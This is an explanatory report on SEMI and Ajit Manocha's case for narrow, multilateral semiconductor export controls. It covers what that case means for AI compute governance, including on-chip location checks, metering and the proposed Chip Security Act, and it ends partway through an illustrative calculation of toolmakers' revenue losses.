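# Ajit Manocha and SEMI on export controls, and what their case means for AI compute governance

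## What have Ajit Manocha and SEMI said about export controls?

Ajit Manocha is president and chief executive of SEMI, the trade association of the companies that supply and make semiconductors. For most of his time in the post, he and his staff have asked the US government to keep its export controls on chip technology narrow and to adopt them together with its allies. They argue that when the United States restricts sales alone, American firms lose customers and research money while the buyer gets comparable goods from someone else. This argument is relevant to AI risk research because many researchers in that field want governments to control chips and the machines that make them. Manocha has no known public position on AI safety, and the link between the two debates is this report's inference.

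### Chipmaking tools and the rules on selling them

Chipmaking tools, which regulators call semiconductor manufacturing equipment, include machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, machines that lay down or etch away thin films, and machines that inspect for defects. Most of the leading suppliers come from three countries: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States, ASML from the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron from Japan. SEMI (2026) put worldwide billings for these tools in the third quarter of 2026 at 45% above a year earlier.

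An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US controls. At a June 2026 webinar of the ESD Alliance (2026), the part of SEMI that represents makers of chip-design software, lawyers from the firm Covington said the American rules cover everything inside the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign product falls under US law if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, generally 25%. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American part, when they are bound for certain users, uses or countries. A Taiwanese factory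 that runs American machines may therefore need the US government's permission to ship a chip to a Chinese customer.

A control is unilateral when one country applies it and other producing countries do not. It is plurilateral when the few countries that produce the item adopt it together. Manocha and SEMI more often write "multilateral", which also covers larger groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on sensitive goods with both civilian and military uses. Foreign availability means that suppliers outside the controlling country sell comparable goods. Design-out means that customers replace American parts or tools with others to escape American controls.

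AI researchers consider the same goods as a means of governing AI. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance uses access to compute, or knowledge about who has it, to steer how people develop and use AI. Export controls are one tool for this. Another is the hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports, verifies or limits where or how someone uses the chip.

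### Whom Manocha and SEMI speak for

Manocha spent most of his career at companies that buy chipmaking tools. According to his SEMI biography, he began as a research scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where his work on manufacturing processes earned more than a dozen patents. He later ran manufacturing at Philips Semiconductors (now NXP) and worldwide operations at the memory-chip maker Spansion, then led GlobalFoundries, which makes chips under contract for other companies. He took over at SEMI on 1 March 2017, as Electronic Design reported in *SEMI appoints Ajit Manocha president and CEO* (2017).

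SEMI has more than 3,000 member companies, and export controls don't affect them all in the same way. SEMI's Board of Industry Leaders includes executives from all five toolmakers named above. It also has executives from chipmakers such as Intel, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, from the chip designer Marvell, and from Google, a cloud company that designs some of its own chips. Chinese companies also belong to SEMI, but the board list names none from mainland China.

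If a US rule stops Applied Materials from selling a machine to a Chinese chip factory, or "fab", Tokyo Electron may win the order. A unilateral control can therefore help a Japanese SEMI member and hurt an American one, at least until the foreign direct product rule also covers Japanese machines. The American firm would want Japan to impose the same ban, while a Chinese fab would want no ban.

Chipmakers and toolmakers can also disagree about export controls. In early 2021 Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States and its allies restrict tool exports to China but keep selling it chips, so that it would stay dependent on foreign suppliers for them. Joe Pasetti, then SEMI's head of public policy, objected in 3D InCites' *Revamping U.S. Export Controls to Benefit the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). He said that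 toolmakers, like chip companies, need foreign revenue to innovate, and that China is trying to replace their products too. He also asked why China's dependence on American chips was worth preserving but its dependence on American tools was not.

That question separates SEMI from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which mainly represents American chip companies, because only SEMI has to find wording that American, Dutch, Japanese and Chinese companies can all accept. The two otherwise overlap a good deal. SEMI's *Ajit Manocha*, an earlier biography, records that he chaired the SIA while he ran GlobalFoundries, and the associations have signed letters together. They also share the argument about money. In comments to BIS on its chipmaking-tool rule, SIA (2024) pointed out that controls shrink the market open to a company and so may reduce its funds.

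SEMI coordinates its members' positions through a committee on trade and export controls that meets monthly, SEMI staff told the ESD Alliance webinar. The committee probably can't agree on much more than a call for narrow and shared controls. Shared controls would help American toolmakers by also restricting rivals who now face no ban, and narrow controls would mean fewer bans for all members.

### The Huawei rules of 2020

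In the winter of 2019–20, Commerce Department officials were drafting rule changes aimed at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. One would have used the foreign direct product rule to require a licence whenever a fab anywhere used American tools to make chips for Huawei. On 18 February 2020 President Trump attacked the idea on Twitter, complaining of the "always used National Security excuse". Manocha sent him a letter of thanks. SEMI (2020) reported on 3 March that the letter had gone out "this week", so it is separate from the one Manocha sent Trump in April.

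In that first letter, Manocha warned that the proposals would confuse supply chains, discourage investment in new capacity and lead companies to design out American technology. Pasetti, who wrote the post, said that SEMI expected fabs outside the United States to buy about $53 billion of tools in 2020. American producers held roughly 40% of that market, so the rules "could" affect more than $21 billion of sales. That figure covers all American tool sales to foreign fabs, and SEMI did not offer it as a forecast of losses.

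Despite Trump's tweet, senior officials had agreed on new measures by early April. On 6 April, nine industry groups, including SEMI and the SIA, wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. In the letter, which SIA (2020) published, they asked for "narrowly tailored" changes and a chance to comment before the rules took effect. Manocha sent Trump a second letter at about the same time. According to eeNews Analog's *Semiconductor industry pushes back against US export controls*, he wrote that more than $20 billion a year in exports was at risk, and added that the change would unsettle supply chains "critical to fighting the Covid-19 pandemic".

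The Commerce Department issued a first rule on 15 May and a much wider one on 17 August. SEMI (2020) responded on 24 August with its sharpest statement of the period. It said the May rule alone had already cost $17 million in sales of American items to firms that had nothing to do with Huawei. A fab that buys an American machine may later need an American licence to serve some customers, a risk it may avoid by buying a Japanese machine. SEMI expected the August rule to spread this fear and speed up efforts to replace American technology. It also argued that lost sales would eventually weaken US security, because global revenue pays for much of the research in American tools and design software.

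Seventeen million dollars is less than 0.1 per cent of $21 billion. The figure covers only about two months and excludes all sales connected with Huawei, so it does not measure the total cost. But it is the only past loss that SEMI quantified in its 2020 letters and statements, and SEMI expected greater harm in the future. SEMI acknowledged that controls have a role in national security, and asked for 120 days to finish items already in production, predictable licence decisions, and flexibility for products unrelated to 5G networks.

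That September, SEMI also warned Ross that restricting SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could disrupt chip production. Pasetti later cited the shortage of chips for cars as an example of what officials had failed to foresee. In November, when BIS was looking for "foundational" technologies to control, SEMI told the agency that most semiconductor technology was not essential to national security and was widely available abroad. It said existing multilateral controls generally covered the exceptions.

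### The letter to Gina Raimondo

Manocha set out his case most fully in a letter of 25 January 2021 to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's choice for commerce secretary. Reuters obtained the letter, and Rappler reported on it. Manocha wrote that controls shared by all major producing countries "create a level playing field, maximize effectiveness, and minimize harm". He argued that unilateral controls on goods with comparable foreign substitutes do little for security and erode any lead the American goods have. As a sign that this was already happening, he noted that foreign competitors were advertising their products as "free from US export controls".

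He also made two arguments that SEMI's shorter statements leave out. The first was that unilateral rules expose American exporters to retaliation, such as a recent Chinese order against foreign laws that reach into China. The second was that as customers design American items out of their products, Washington loses information about what those products can do and where their makers are heading. eeNews Europe's *SEMI urges US to review China export controls* highlighted this second point. It is perhaps his most interesting argument for anyone who wants to know who has advanced chips, because it treats trade as a source of information.

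The evidence was in the appendix, which charted the foreign suppliers of each main type of chipmaking tool and material. SEMI reported that buyers could find competitive alternatives outside the United States for nearly all of them. SEMI compiled the charts itself, and its members had an interest in what they showed. More importantly, a Dutch or Japanese substitute defeats an American ban only while its own government allows the sale. Manocha accepted this and therefore called for a plurilateral regime among the handful of exporting countries. He suggested working with the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and SEMI supplied a list of issues for the negotiators.

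His immediate requests were more modest. He wanted a formal review with industry comment, and no new unilateral controls until it was finished. He asked Raimondo to correct the August 2020 rule, which had unintentionally covered some foreign-made production and test equipment. He also asked her to clear the backlog of licence applications, because a long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal.

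### Milder words after 2022

BIS nevertheless expanded the controls in October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools and limiting the help that Americans could give to certain Chinese fabs. It widened those rules on 17 October 2023, and SEMI (2023) responded the same day in two sentences. SEMI recognised the administration's security aims and, "given the risks of unilateral and broad controls", promised to study the consequences and report them. It gave no figure for lost sales and made no request.

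SEMI did not explain the softer tone. One possible reason is that its main complaint had weakened, because by then Washington had enlisted, or pressured, Japan and the Netherlands to curb their own sales. Manocha's view of governments had also changed. In an interview published on 5 October, he told The Washington Times (2023) that he used to want them to stay out of the industry, but "Now, I want them in!" He said governments should solve security problems together without disrupting supply chains. He described SEMI as neutral in the contest between the United States and China, with members from both countries that must comply with international trade rules to belong. As an example of what SEMI could do, he said it had acted as a back channel when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. He said he advised Seoul not to retaliate and Tokyo on how to limit the damage,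 and that the export approval process came down to 30 days.

Asked in the interview about Chinese efforts to catch up, Manocha said that advanced machines embody many trade secrets and that companies without them face "an uphill battle". If so, a ban that the Netherlands and Japan share can hold a buyer back for some time. His remark is consistent with his 2021 letter, but it weakens any broader reading of the industry's case in which controls on tools achieve little or always fail.

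Manocha was relaxed about countries that want their own chip industries. "You call it nationalization; I call it chip supremacy," he said in Tech Wire Asia's *Semiconductor*, an interview from a trade show in Malaysia. This view suits SEMI's members because every new national fab is a customer for them.

While SEMI called for allied action in Washington, its European branch urged restraint. Evertiq's *SEMI Europe advises against export controls* reports that in March 2024 the branch advised the EU to treat export controls as "a last resort for cases with genuine concerns for national security" and said member states should speak with a common voice. The two messages are compatible if the goal is a short list of controls that everyone applies. But in practice, telling Washington to wait for its allies while telling those allies to hold back will slow both. In September 2024 the United States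 and several allies still added controls on advanced tools, quantum technology and a new transistor design. They did so through a plurilateral framework outside Wassenaar, similar to the format Manocha had recommended.

### "American AI leadership"

AI became central to SEMI's appeals in Washington in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025, SEMI commented on a new federal programme to promote exports of American AI. It argued that the programme should cover chipmaking technology, with faster licensing among the benefits, because that technology is part of the foundations of the "AI technology stack". It also recommended "risk-based licensing to prevent misuse or diversion of AI technologies". This recommendation, though made in a comment on promoting exports, is about as close as SEMI's policy papers come to the concerns of AI governance researchers.

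SEMI's policy strategy, *Securing the Semiconductor Supply Chain to Enable American AI Leadership* (2026), was announced on 28 January. Under trade policy it asks for "narrowly tailored, multilateral export controls", nearly the same wording as in 2020. In March, 85 industry representatives went to Washington to promote the strategy and pressed for licensing reform and more transparency in how BIS handles applications. *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), SEMI's July letter to four cabinet secretaries, went further in tone, saying that SEMI's members "ardently support" the administration's efforts to secure American leadership in AI. The wording is striking because SEMI has Chinese companies among its members and its president had called the association neutral less than three years before.

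Manocha's own quoted words are more guarded. In the January announcement he listed AI as one of several fields that depend on chips and tied American leadership in semiconductors to "clear, predictable, and forward-looking policy execution". He did not mention export controls. In October 2026 he told Liu that AI and quantum computing were driving the industry's growth (Liu, 2026, *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035*). By then the industry's annual revenue had passed $1 trillion, a level he had predicted in 2023 that it would reach in 2030.

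SEMI's request has hardly changed since 2020, but the reason it gives has followed the priorities of whoever governs in Washington: the pandemic in 2020, competitiveness and alliances in 2021, and AI in 2026. The argument may still be right, but the phrase "AI leadership" in SEMI's papers is weak evidence of what its members think about AI.

### Three claims behind the case

The case rests on three empirical claims. The first is that unilateral controls fail because buyers find comparable products elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on the product and the date, so a chart from 2021 cannot establish it for 2026. The second is that lost sales weaken research because foreign revenue pays for it, which can be tested against what toolmakers earned and spent after the controls arrived. The third is that allies must act together for a control to work. Congress is considering how to achieve this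 in the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

If the allies join the controls, the buyer has fewer other suppliers, and the claim that controls fail is much weaker. The claim about research money is weakened less, because a joint ban stops Tokyo Electron from taking Applied Materials' order but still leaves both companies without the sale.

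## Why do AI governance researchers want to control chips, and would industry accept controls built into them?

AI governance researchers want to control chips because chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into an AI model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rated compute, data, algorithms and human talent on how easily a government can detect each input, deny it to someone and measure it, and on how few firms supply it. They rated compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any.

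A large training run is easy to detect because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is also easy to measure, because an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Both properties support what Sastry and colleagues call visibility, meaning knowledge of who is developing and using advanced AI. A government could require cloud companies to report customers who rent very large amounts of compute, or keep a registry of advanced chips and their owners.

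Chips are also "excludable", meaning whoever holds one can keep others from using it. A published algorithm isn't excludable because anyone can copy it, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Excludability supports allocation, which means steering compute towards some developers or projects and away from others. It also supports enforcement, since a government could order cloud companies to cut off a developer that breaks a safety law.

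These proposals are more practical because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML builds these machines. With the cooperation of a few such firms, a government can track or stop most of the supply. Both companies have executives on SEMI's board, so SEMI's members would have to carry out much of what these researchers propose.

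Sastry and colleagues think regulators would miss the worst risks if they instead waited to police how people use finished models. Running a single copy of a model takes fairly little compute, so thieves could run a stolen model where no regulator would notice. Training a model takes far more compute and is therefore easier to detect.

They also acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, and that some specialised models may be dangerous even though they are small. One risk they list is "decoupling", in which controls push buyers towards other suppliers, which is close to Manocha's warning about design-out. Their recommended safeguards include exempting small-scale compute and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technologies. SEMI could probably support both, since they would keep controls narrow.

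### A lead over China, or safer AI everywhere

People who favour chip controls often merge two aims. One is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The other is to make the development of advanced AI safer wherever it happens, including in the United States.

Export controls serve the first aim directly but do little for the second, because they put no limits on American developers. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to the second aim by requiring developers to report very large training runs to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A lead over China could help with safety if American developers used the extra time to test their models more carefully, but export controls don't require them to.

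A global safety regime would need China's participation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a plan for such a regime by Haydn Belfield, a co-author of Sastry's. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors work with the consent of the states they visit. If China refused to sign a similar treaty for chips, inspectors could not enter its data centres or chip factories, and one of the world's main AI developers would be outside the regime.

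Belfield's plan also includes a US-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI, so it has both aims, and they may conflict. China has less reason to accept inspections if it expects the other side to use the regime to keep it behind, and it would probably want access to chips in return.

### US controls on AI chips in late 2026

The current US rules mainly serve the first aim. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the government still allows Nvidia's H200 chip into China case by case.

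Until November 2026 these rules had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. BIS addressed this in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

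The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Another part of the rule directly affects SEMI's members, because contract chipmakers and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not covered.

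In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS never enforced the rule, and had announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it.

The November rule is narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, but it is not what SEMI has asked for. It is unilateral, and BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. It also took effect on publication, with 60 days for comment afterwards, whereas SEMI and SIA had asked in 2020 for a chance to comment first. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

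### How controls inside a chip would work

A licence governs the sale, and after that the exporter depends largely on the buyer's honesty. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would let someone check or limit what happens to the chip later.

The simplest built-in control verifies a chip's location. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit, and servers in several places can narrow down its location further. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a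 chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. A better option would be to extract the secret key and let a computer in the approved country answer instead. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Metering counts the operations a chip performs, which would help a regulator check whether a developer had exceeded a legal limit on training compute. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware, so a determined owner could probably tamper with them. One alternative is to spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another is to put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI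 chip and pass all data through it. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Licensing adds a limit to the count by giving the chip an allowance of computation, which it uses up as it works. To get more, the chip sends a fresh random number to the licensing authority, which returns a signed licence. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits, and the random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Without a valid licence, the chip slows down or stops. In a scheme that RAND researchers described, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

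Proof of training is meant to show how a developer used its compute. While a model trains, the chip's firmware periodically records a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer later gives inspectors the saved weights and a record of the data and the training method. The inspectors rerun parts of the training and check that the results match. To protect trade secrets, they could do this on a computer cluster that both sides trust. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

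### What is ready and what isn't

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and sorted them into 20 mechanisms. His broad definition includes ordinary export controls and inspections. Some mechanisms appear twice in the table because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
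| Deployable now | Cloud usage and billing records; software that recognises AI training when the customer cooperates; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspections; refusal of service by cloud companies; export controls on chips; restrictions on chipmaking tools; compute licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Recognition of training that a customer tries to disguise; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registries; remote checks that use existing security features; limits on the networks that connect chips |
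| Needs research and development | Metering on the chip; proof of training; private verification of workloads; guarantee processors; off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; networking limits inside the chip |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, mainly metering, proof of training and enforcement by the chip itself, are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. That is five and a half to eight years in total. Chipmaking may become less concentrated in that time, which would make it harder for governments to make every manufacturer include the mechanisms.

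Ansari based these ratings on published work and did not build or attack any of the mechanisms. Chip companies may also have made undisclosed progress. But the general pattern is plausible, because a treaty has to withstand cheating by governments, which have laboratories that can open and alter a chip. Ansari argues that a mechanism doesn't need to be tamper-proof if tampering is expensive for companies and leaves traces that inspectors can find. A treaty could also start with physical inspections, which he rates as ready to use now, although inspectors can't watch a data centre all the time.

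### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the main political dispute about these mechanisms concerns the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill by citing an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024.

The proposal has become milder. Representative Bill Foster first wanted rules that would verify chips' locations and also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), required only location verification and extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. The June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let the Commerce Department accept timed signals, periodic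 inspections, or a reliable company's statement that it still controls all its chips.

Under the June text, Commerce would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. It would then have until one year after the Act's passage to issue a final rule for advanced data-centre chips that go abroad. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the Act would not directly make American AI development safer. Commerce would also assess foreign competitors every year. The bill incorporates the industry's argument about foreign availability by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without them.

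SIA opposed the Act on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips.

"Untested" is fair if it means that nobody has verified chip locations this way worldwide, but "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, since Ansari rates software location checks as near-term and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that prototypes already run on H100 chips. Foster has said that representatives of Nvidia, an SIA member, told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That is only Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond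 to requests for comment. SIA's objection is also weaker against the June text, because Commerce could choose inspections, which need no new technology.

Some critics think the Act is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

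Six companies endorsed the Act in June 2026. The OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) describes them as technology-tracking firms, so they might sell the services that the Act would require. Their support is some evidence that the technology works, but it does not show that chipmakers or their customers would accept it. GeoComply, a location-verification company with a similar interest, had already called for the Act in February in ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026). FDD Action (2026) published a separate coalition letter of 17 June that also supported mandatory location checks, mainly on national security grounds.

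SEMI has no known public position on the Act, and SIA's position should not be taken as SEMI's. Many SEMI members would have no direct duties under the Act, because the June text exempts companies that manufacture chips but do not design them, and it does not cover chipmaking tools. Members that design their own data-centre chips would have more reason to object. In December 2025, SEMI recommended risk-based licensing, which could include a location check, but SEMI did not mention one.

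### Could monitored chips replace sales bans?

Supporters of the Act argue that it would help exporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the government must now choose between blocking sales to whole regions and letting smugglers take some of the chips. If exporters could show where their chips were, the government could allow more sales to trusted buyers, which would fit SEMI's demand for narrow controls. Proof of location would clearly be useful under the November rule, because BIS added the five countries over fears of diversion. BIS would have much less reason to worry about a Malaysian company if its chips regularly confirmed that they were in Malaysia.

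However, the June text does not guarantee this exchange. It requires Commerce to include any recommendations for looser export rules in its report, but Commerce could recommend none. Exporters would have to bear the cost of verification without knowing whether they would get better access later. They would have a stronger reason to support a bill that exempted verified chips from some licence requirements.

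Location checks would also leave much of the current export controls in place. They can't detect remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where it is supposed to be. They can't replace limits on sales to China, because the US government objects to what Chinese buyers might do with the chips, which location doesn't reveal. And they wouldn't ease the controls on American toolmakers, because the checks are built into AI chips and the toolmakers sell chipmaking machines.

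The industry's main reply is that foreign buyers would distrust monitored chips. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) warned that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Manocha's 2021 letter had noted similar advertising by foreign competitors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. In 1994, an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

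The comparison is weak for timed signals, which reveal a chip's approximate location but nothing about the data on it. Buyers may still worry about later requirements, and a foreign government could reasonably ask whether a location check will become an off-switch. The June version of the Act says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, and it leaves Commerce's other powers intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the text when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The Act also provides for repeated reviews of whether the mechanisms need strengthening.

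How much this distrust would matter depends on what else the buyer could get. A buyer in Brazil or Thailand now faces a licence requirement and may prefer a monitored Nvidia chip to a long wait or a refusal. For a buyer in a country with no such requirement, monitoring would be a new burden with no benefit. Commerce could reduce the problem by asking for less in low-risk countries, which the June text allows. Chinese suppliers also can't yet meet world demand, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes, so many buyers who dislike monitoring would have no other supplier. ITI's warning will become more serious if Chinese suppliers become able to meet that demand.

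The distrust argument is strongest against the mechanisms that would do most for AI safety. A regulator who wants to limit dangerous training anywhere in the world needs metering, proof of training or licences, and a location check provides none of these. But if one government can withhold licences, it has power over every data centre that uses the chip. Ansari expects many countries to find this unacceptable, and he doubts that better engineering alone can solve the problem. Some researchers have suggested that several governments share control, so that no single one could switch off another country's chips. Nobody has yet designed such a system in detail, and it would still depend on China and the United States agreeing to take part.

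## Do export controls weaken toolmakers by costing them sales and research money?

Chinese companies can't supply many alternatives to monitored American chips until Chinese fabs have the tools to make them. The industry warns that export controls will make this happen sooner. SEMI has argued since 2020 that lost sales in China leave American toolmakers with less money for research. In the industry's account, rivals gain that revenue and learn from running their machines in working fabs, and Chinese fabs eventually replace American tools altogether, including types that Washington never restricted.

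American toolmakers have probably lost some sales in China because of export controls, but there is little sign so far that they have cut research. Chinese fabs are replacing American tools, though they had planned to do so before the controls and still can't replace the most difficult ones.

Design-out should worry supporters of compute governance as much as it worries shareholders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers tool controls among the most important ways to keep China dependent on foreign chips. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, credits them with significantly setting back China's AI chipmaking. But these controls work only while China needs foreign tools. If Chinese fabs could make advanced AI chips entirely with Chinese machines, the United States could not withhold those chips or require location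 checks in them.

### Sales in China kept growing until 2024

For *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, added up the revenue that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA reported from China. It grew faster than their revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figures were partly estimated. ASML and the two largest Japanese suppliers also did better in China than elsewhere.

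That is evidence against the claim that the controls quickly ruined the toolmakers' Chinese business, but it doesn't show that the controls cost them nothing. Allen thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese fabs stockpiled machines because they expected further bans. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Some of the sales in those years therefore replaced later ones.

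Revenue figures also don't show what the companies would have sold without controls. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich report that American toolmakers told them their growth in China was well below what it would otherwise have been. This report also came from CSIS, with funding from Applied Materials and the smaller toolmaker Onto Innovation, which both gain from looser rules. Allen's report had funding from RAND, a research organisation that doesn't sell tools. Reinsch and his co-authors acknowledge that there is little public data on how much business American firms have lost, and add that companies are reluctant to discuss it in front of investors.

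Their best statistical evidence is a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which associated export controls with an 8.6% fall in revenue at affected American companies. Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, describes a New York Fed analysis, apparently the same one, as covering controls in all industries since 1997. If so, the 8.6% figure isn't specific to toolmakers. SEMI may find more use in the study's other result, that American firms became more likely after the controls to drop Chinese customers the rules didn't target, perhaps because they feared breaking the rules by accident. Clearer rules could prevent some of these lost sales without allowing the sale of any restricted machine.

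China's share of toolmakers' revenue has since fallen. China provided 36% of Applied Materials' revenue in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025). In an earnings call transcribed by MarketBeat (2025), the company's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, put China's share of systems and service revenue at 28% for fiscal 2025 and 25% for the final quarter. He said several changes in trade rules had shrunk the part of the Chinese market open to the company.

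But ASML, which had also earned 36% of its revenue in China in 2024, expected only about 20% in 2026 and called the preceding period abnormally high, Tom's Hardware reports. Tokyo Electron expected China's share of its revenue to fall from more than 40% to about 35%. Since the share dropped at American, Dutch and Japanese companies alike, the end of stockpiling probably explains a good part of the decline. The share also varies widely from quarter to quarter. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) gives China's share of Lam's sales as 43% in the September 2025 quarter, 26% in the June 2026 quarter and 35% in the next. Lam says the licence rules have already reduced its Chinese revenue, but those three figures don't show by how much.

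The controls had a clearer effect on where American companies ship from. Allen compared the three companies' equipment sales to China with exports of such equipment from the United States to China. The sales were 1.6 times the exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Some early rules applied only to goods shipped from the United States. KLA's chief executive told investors in 2020 that one of them would affect tools made in California, and KLA also had factories in Singapore and Israel. The ratio had been rising since 2016, when it was 1.1, so controls may not be the only reason for the increase. The companies kept the revenue from equipment shipped from other countries, so the shift more likely hurt American factory workers.

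### From lost sales to lost research

A simple calculation shows how much depends on where the lost demand goes.

**Illustration (assumed numbers, not an estimate).** A toolmaker earns 36% of its revenue in China, and controls cost it a quarter of those sales. Its revenue falls by 0.36 × 0.25 = 9%. Now suppose that two thirds of the lost demand moves to fabs in other countries, which buy the same machines from the same company. Revenue then falls by only 3%. In general,

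loss of revenue = *s* × *l* × (1 − *m*),

where *s* is China's share of revenue, *l* is the fraction of Chinese sales lost, and *m* is the fraction of those lost sales that the company recovers elsewhere. If the company always spends the same share of revenue on research, its research budget falls by the same percentage.

The value of *s* is the easiest to find because companies publish it, but the 36% figure is from a year of stockpiling. If *s* is instead the 25% that Applied Materials reported for late 2025, the losses would be about 6% and 2%.

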